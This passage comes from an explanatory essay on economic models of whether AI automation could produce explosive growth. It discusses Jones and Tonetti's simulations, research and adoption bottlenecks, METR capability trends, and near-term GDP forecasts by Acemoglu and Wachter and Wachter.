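If displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, automating the first half of all tasks raises output by a third, while automating another 4 percent, from 95 to 99 percent, doubles output. By then everything machines do is abundant, so the remaining human tasks limit output. Reallocating workers adds to the effect, because cutting the remaining tasks from 5 percent to 1 percent lets five times as many people work on each. Jones therefore expects the large gains from AI to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

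If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. But the slowdown could be many years away. With full reallocation and σ at 0.3, output could grow by 30 percent a year for 16 years before it reached the 72-fold limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar calculation to argue that growth could become explosive even if people keep some essential jobs. They acknowledge that assuming infinite productivity overstates the result. If AI increased the inputs to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, a small fraction of the human workforce.

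Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as tasks that machines cannot do, because people would have to supervise it. If supervision left people with a quarter of all tasks and σ were one-third, fully automating the rest would raise output eightfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23 percent a year, which is below Davidson's threshold but still about ten times the American rate.

### Bottlenecks in research

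Automating research would speed up progress only if AI could do or avoid the slowest parts of the research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Benjamin Jones that research has its own cost disease, because steps that are hard to improve come to limit the rest. Clinical trials already limit drug research in this way.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply with a model in which progress in one field helps others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

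This result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough, but whether they will is the main point in dispute. If laboratory work and clinical trials are hard to automate, progress in software may not spread quickly to medicine or materials.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress that such arguments often combine, and argues that lasting acceleration needs both. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, while greater capability lets each of them do more kinds of work. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of research costs and eventually limit the speed of research. If only capability improves, there are too few automated researchers to take full advantage of it.

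AI systems have recently improved very quickly at the computer-based part of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that they now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and predicts that they will automate most AI research within a few years. The testing organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). In March 2025 the best AI systems completed about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. By November 2026 they completed about half of the tasks that take up to 27 hours, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

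This progress makes the premise of automated research much more plausible for software than it was when Davidson wrote. It also supports the claim that AI could do most cognitive work. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they provide little evidence about whether robots can rewire buildings or care for patients.

### Adoption, land and human services

Companies and governments may be slow to let machines do work that the machines could already do. In 2005, driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-one years later, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but the company had just paused freeway trips after several cars entered a section closed for construction, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Jones notes that electricity and computers each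 took about fifty years to change the economy.

Even an enormous gain in output would mean slower annual growth if the transition took longer. If automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, which would raise the average to between 26 and 36 percent. Their argument depends on the size of the gain, because a hundredfold rise over 40 years would also average only 12 percent a year. They add that growth would be fastest towards the end, when machines took over the last human tasks.

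Laws could delay automation further, for instance by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could resist such large economic and military incentives for decades. To keep its industrial technology at home, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled machines and blueprints abroad until England gave up the policy in the 1840s. Modern AI may be easier to control than a spinning machine as long as it depends on huge data centres, but it may become harder to control than one once ordinary computers can run it.

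Land and other natural resources would also limit growth at some point. Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so output could grow more than 60-fold even if land were used no more efficiently. At 30 percent a year, that growth would take about 16 years, so land could end explosive growth only after it had begun.

People may also want some things done by humans. Jones mentions art, music and sport, where the performer is part of what the audience pays for, as in Baumol's string quartet. If human services made up half of all spending and their output barely grew, everything else would have to grow by 60 percent a year for GDP to grow by 30 percent.

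Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such objections often underestimate what a machine that could replace a worker would be able to do. Someone who prefers a human doctor today might change their mind if an automated one were cheaper, always available and more accurate. This argument is more convincing for diagnosis than for sport. Chess computers have long beaten every human player, but they have not replaced human tournaments. The effect on growth depends on how much people would spend on such services once other goods were cheap, and no current data can show that.

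Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They estimate a roughly even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against confidence in that figure because growth models have never been tested under such conditions. They also report that Davidson tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance of explosive growth if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

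### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti used their account of past automation to simulate the future. The figures here come from their March 2026 draft. The simulation starts in 2020 and works as a loop:

1. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research.
2. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people.
3. Firms give machines more tasks, in research as well as in production.
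4. Output rises, which pays for more research.

In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Doubling research eventually improves the stock of ideas by about a quarter, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. In the baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In one alternative, machines eventually do every task, and in the other, people always keep 3 percent of tasks.

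Jones and Tonetti run the simulation with two sets of numbers. In the first, past trends in American private business continue, while in the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
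| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome in the baseline | Growth of 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, growth would speed up so slowly that the acceleration would be hard to notice for decades. The gap of 13 percent by 2060 amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The two scenarios with alternative endings are almost identical to the baseline for the first 75 years, so growth statistics from that period could not show whether machines would eventually do every task.

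In the other simulation, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite within forty years. Infinite income is impossible in reality, so the date shows only when the model breaks down. If people must always do some of the tasks, income stays finite. The date also depends on the starting point. The simulated economy was already growing by 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual American trend. If the whole economy instead began to resemble the computer industry in 2026, the same path would lead to infinite income in the mid-2060s.

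The results depend heavily on how fast firms automate. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. If n is population growth, long-run growth in income per person is

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

when Φ is below 1. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. They give a rough formula for Φ based on the initial automation rate x, in percent a year:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x)/3

The 0.5 is the rate at which people improve, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. An automation rate of 1.7 percent makes Φ almost exactly 1, and a rate of 4 percent makes it about 2. In the full model, Φ is 0.95 in the slower case, and this value produces the long-run growth of 19 percent.

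With the other numbers fixed, an automation rate of 1.8 percent would raise Φ above 1 in the rough formula, and growth would eventually explode. At half the estimated rate, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 percent a year, slower than today. The automation rate is so uncertain that Jones and Tonetti's data cannot show which of these futures is more likely. Slow acceleration over the next few decades is a more robust result, because Φ has to be well above 1 for growth to explode soon.

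Growth is slightly faster in later versions. Jones's slides from May 2026 show small increases in the slower case. Bayesian Investor, discussing a later version of the paper, gives 13 percent growth by 2040 in the faster case, up from nearly 10 percent in the March version.

### Is the model too slow?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The disagreement is mostly about robots. The essay predicts that robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030, and that by then AI will outperform people at any of Jones and Tonetti's difficult tasks that the economy needs.

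The evidence for this date is indirect. Bayesian Investor argues that the rapid progress METR measures will extend to physical work. Recent experiments with robot hands suggest that better software can overcome some hardware limits. But robots that perform well in a laboratory still have to become cheap and reliable, and manufacturers have to build hundreds of millions of them before they can replace most physical labour.

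Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more to the model's structure than to its speed. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task in fixed proportions, although companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development separately from the rest of the economy. Coey adds that AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier findings. Estimates from past decades would then no longer apply.

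Research aimed at bottlenecks would shorten the wait if some tasks have stayed manual because nobody worked hard on automating them. It would help less if those tasks are hard to automate for physical or social reasons. Coey also suggests adding a separate stock of digital workers to the model. Machines in the existing model completely replace people in any task they can do cheaply enough, so this addition would matter only if digital workers multiplied faster than other machines or could do tasks that only people can do in the model. Coey grants that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

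### Forecasts for the next decade

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares near-term forecasts that range from a gain of about 0.12 percent a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to growth of 30 percent or more by the end of the decade, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers possible.

Acemoglu (2024) applied Hulten's theorem to tasks. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and that firms could profitably automate a little under a quarter of those within ten years, or about 4.6 percent of all tasks. If the costs of those tasks fall by an average of 15 percent, TFP rises by 0.046 × 15, or about 0.7 percent, over the decade. That adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

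Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that some of these inputs were too low. They applied the same approach with their own reading of the evidence and found an increase of about 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. That is roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure and would raise American growth from 2 percent to 2.7, a large change by historical standards but far from explosive.

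Both estimates count savings on existing tasks over ten years and leave out the feedback from automated research, so they do not test the argument for explosive growth. Acemoglu's inputs also date from a time when AI systems could not reliably complete an hour of skilled software work. The share of tasks that firms can profitably automate is probably higher now, though weak links and slow adoption could still keep the effect on TFP small.

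Wachter and Wachter infer productivity growth from what technology companies spend, rather than from estimates of tasks. In their model, a company's best stock of equipment is proportional to its productivity, so a company that expects its equipment to produce much more will build much more of it. They also assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even. Under these assumptions, productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending projected for 2027.

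That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance in each of two years. If both occur, the additional growth by 2030 would be 58 points according to the paper's abstract, but about 40 according to its introduction. AI would then make up as much as 39 percent of the economy, compared with 8 percent in the most modest scenario.

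The first step is based on actual investment plans and shows that companies are acting as if AI will raise output far more than Acemoglu estimated. The companies may be wrong, or may be spending partly to keep up with rivals. The larger scenarios have weaker support, because Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probability to represent maximum uncertainty about further jumps rather than estimating it from the spending.
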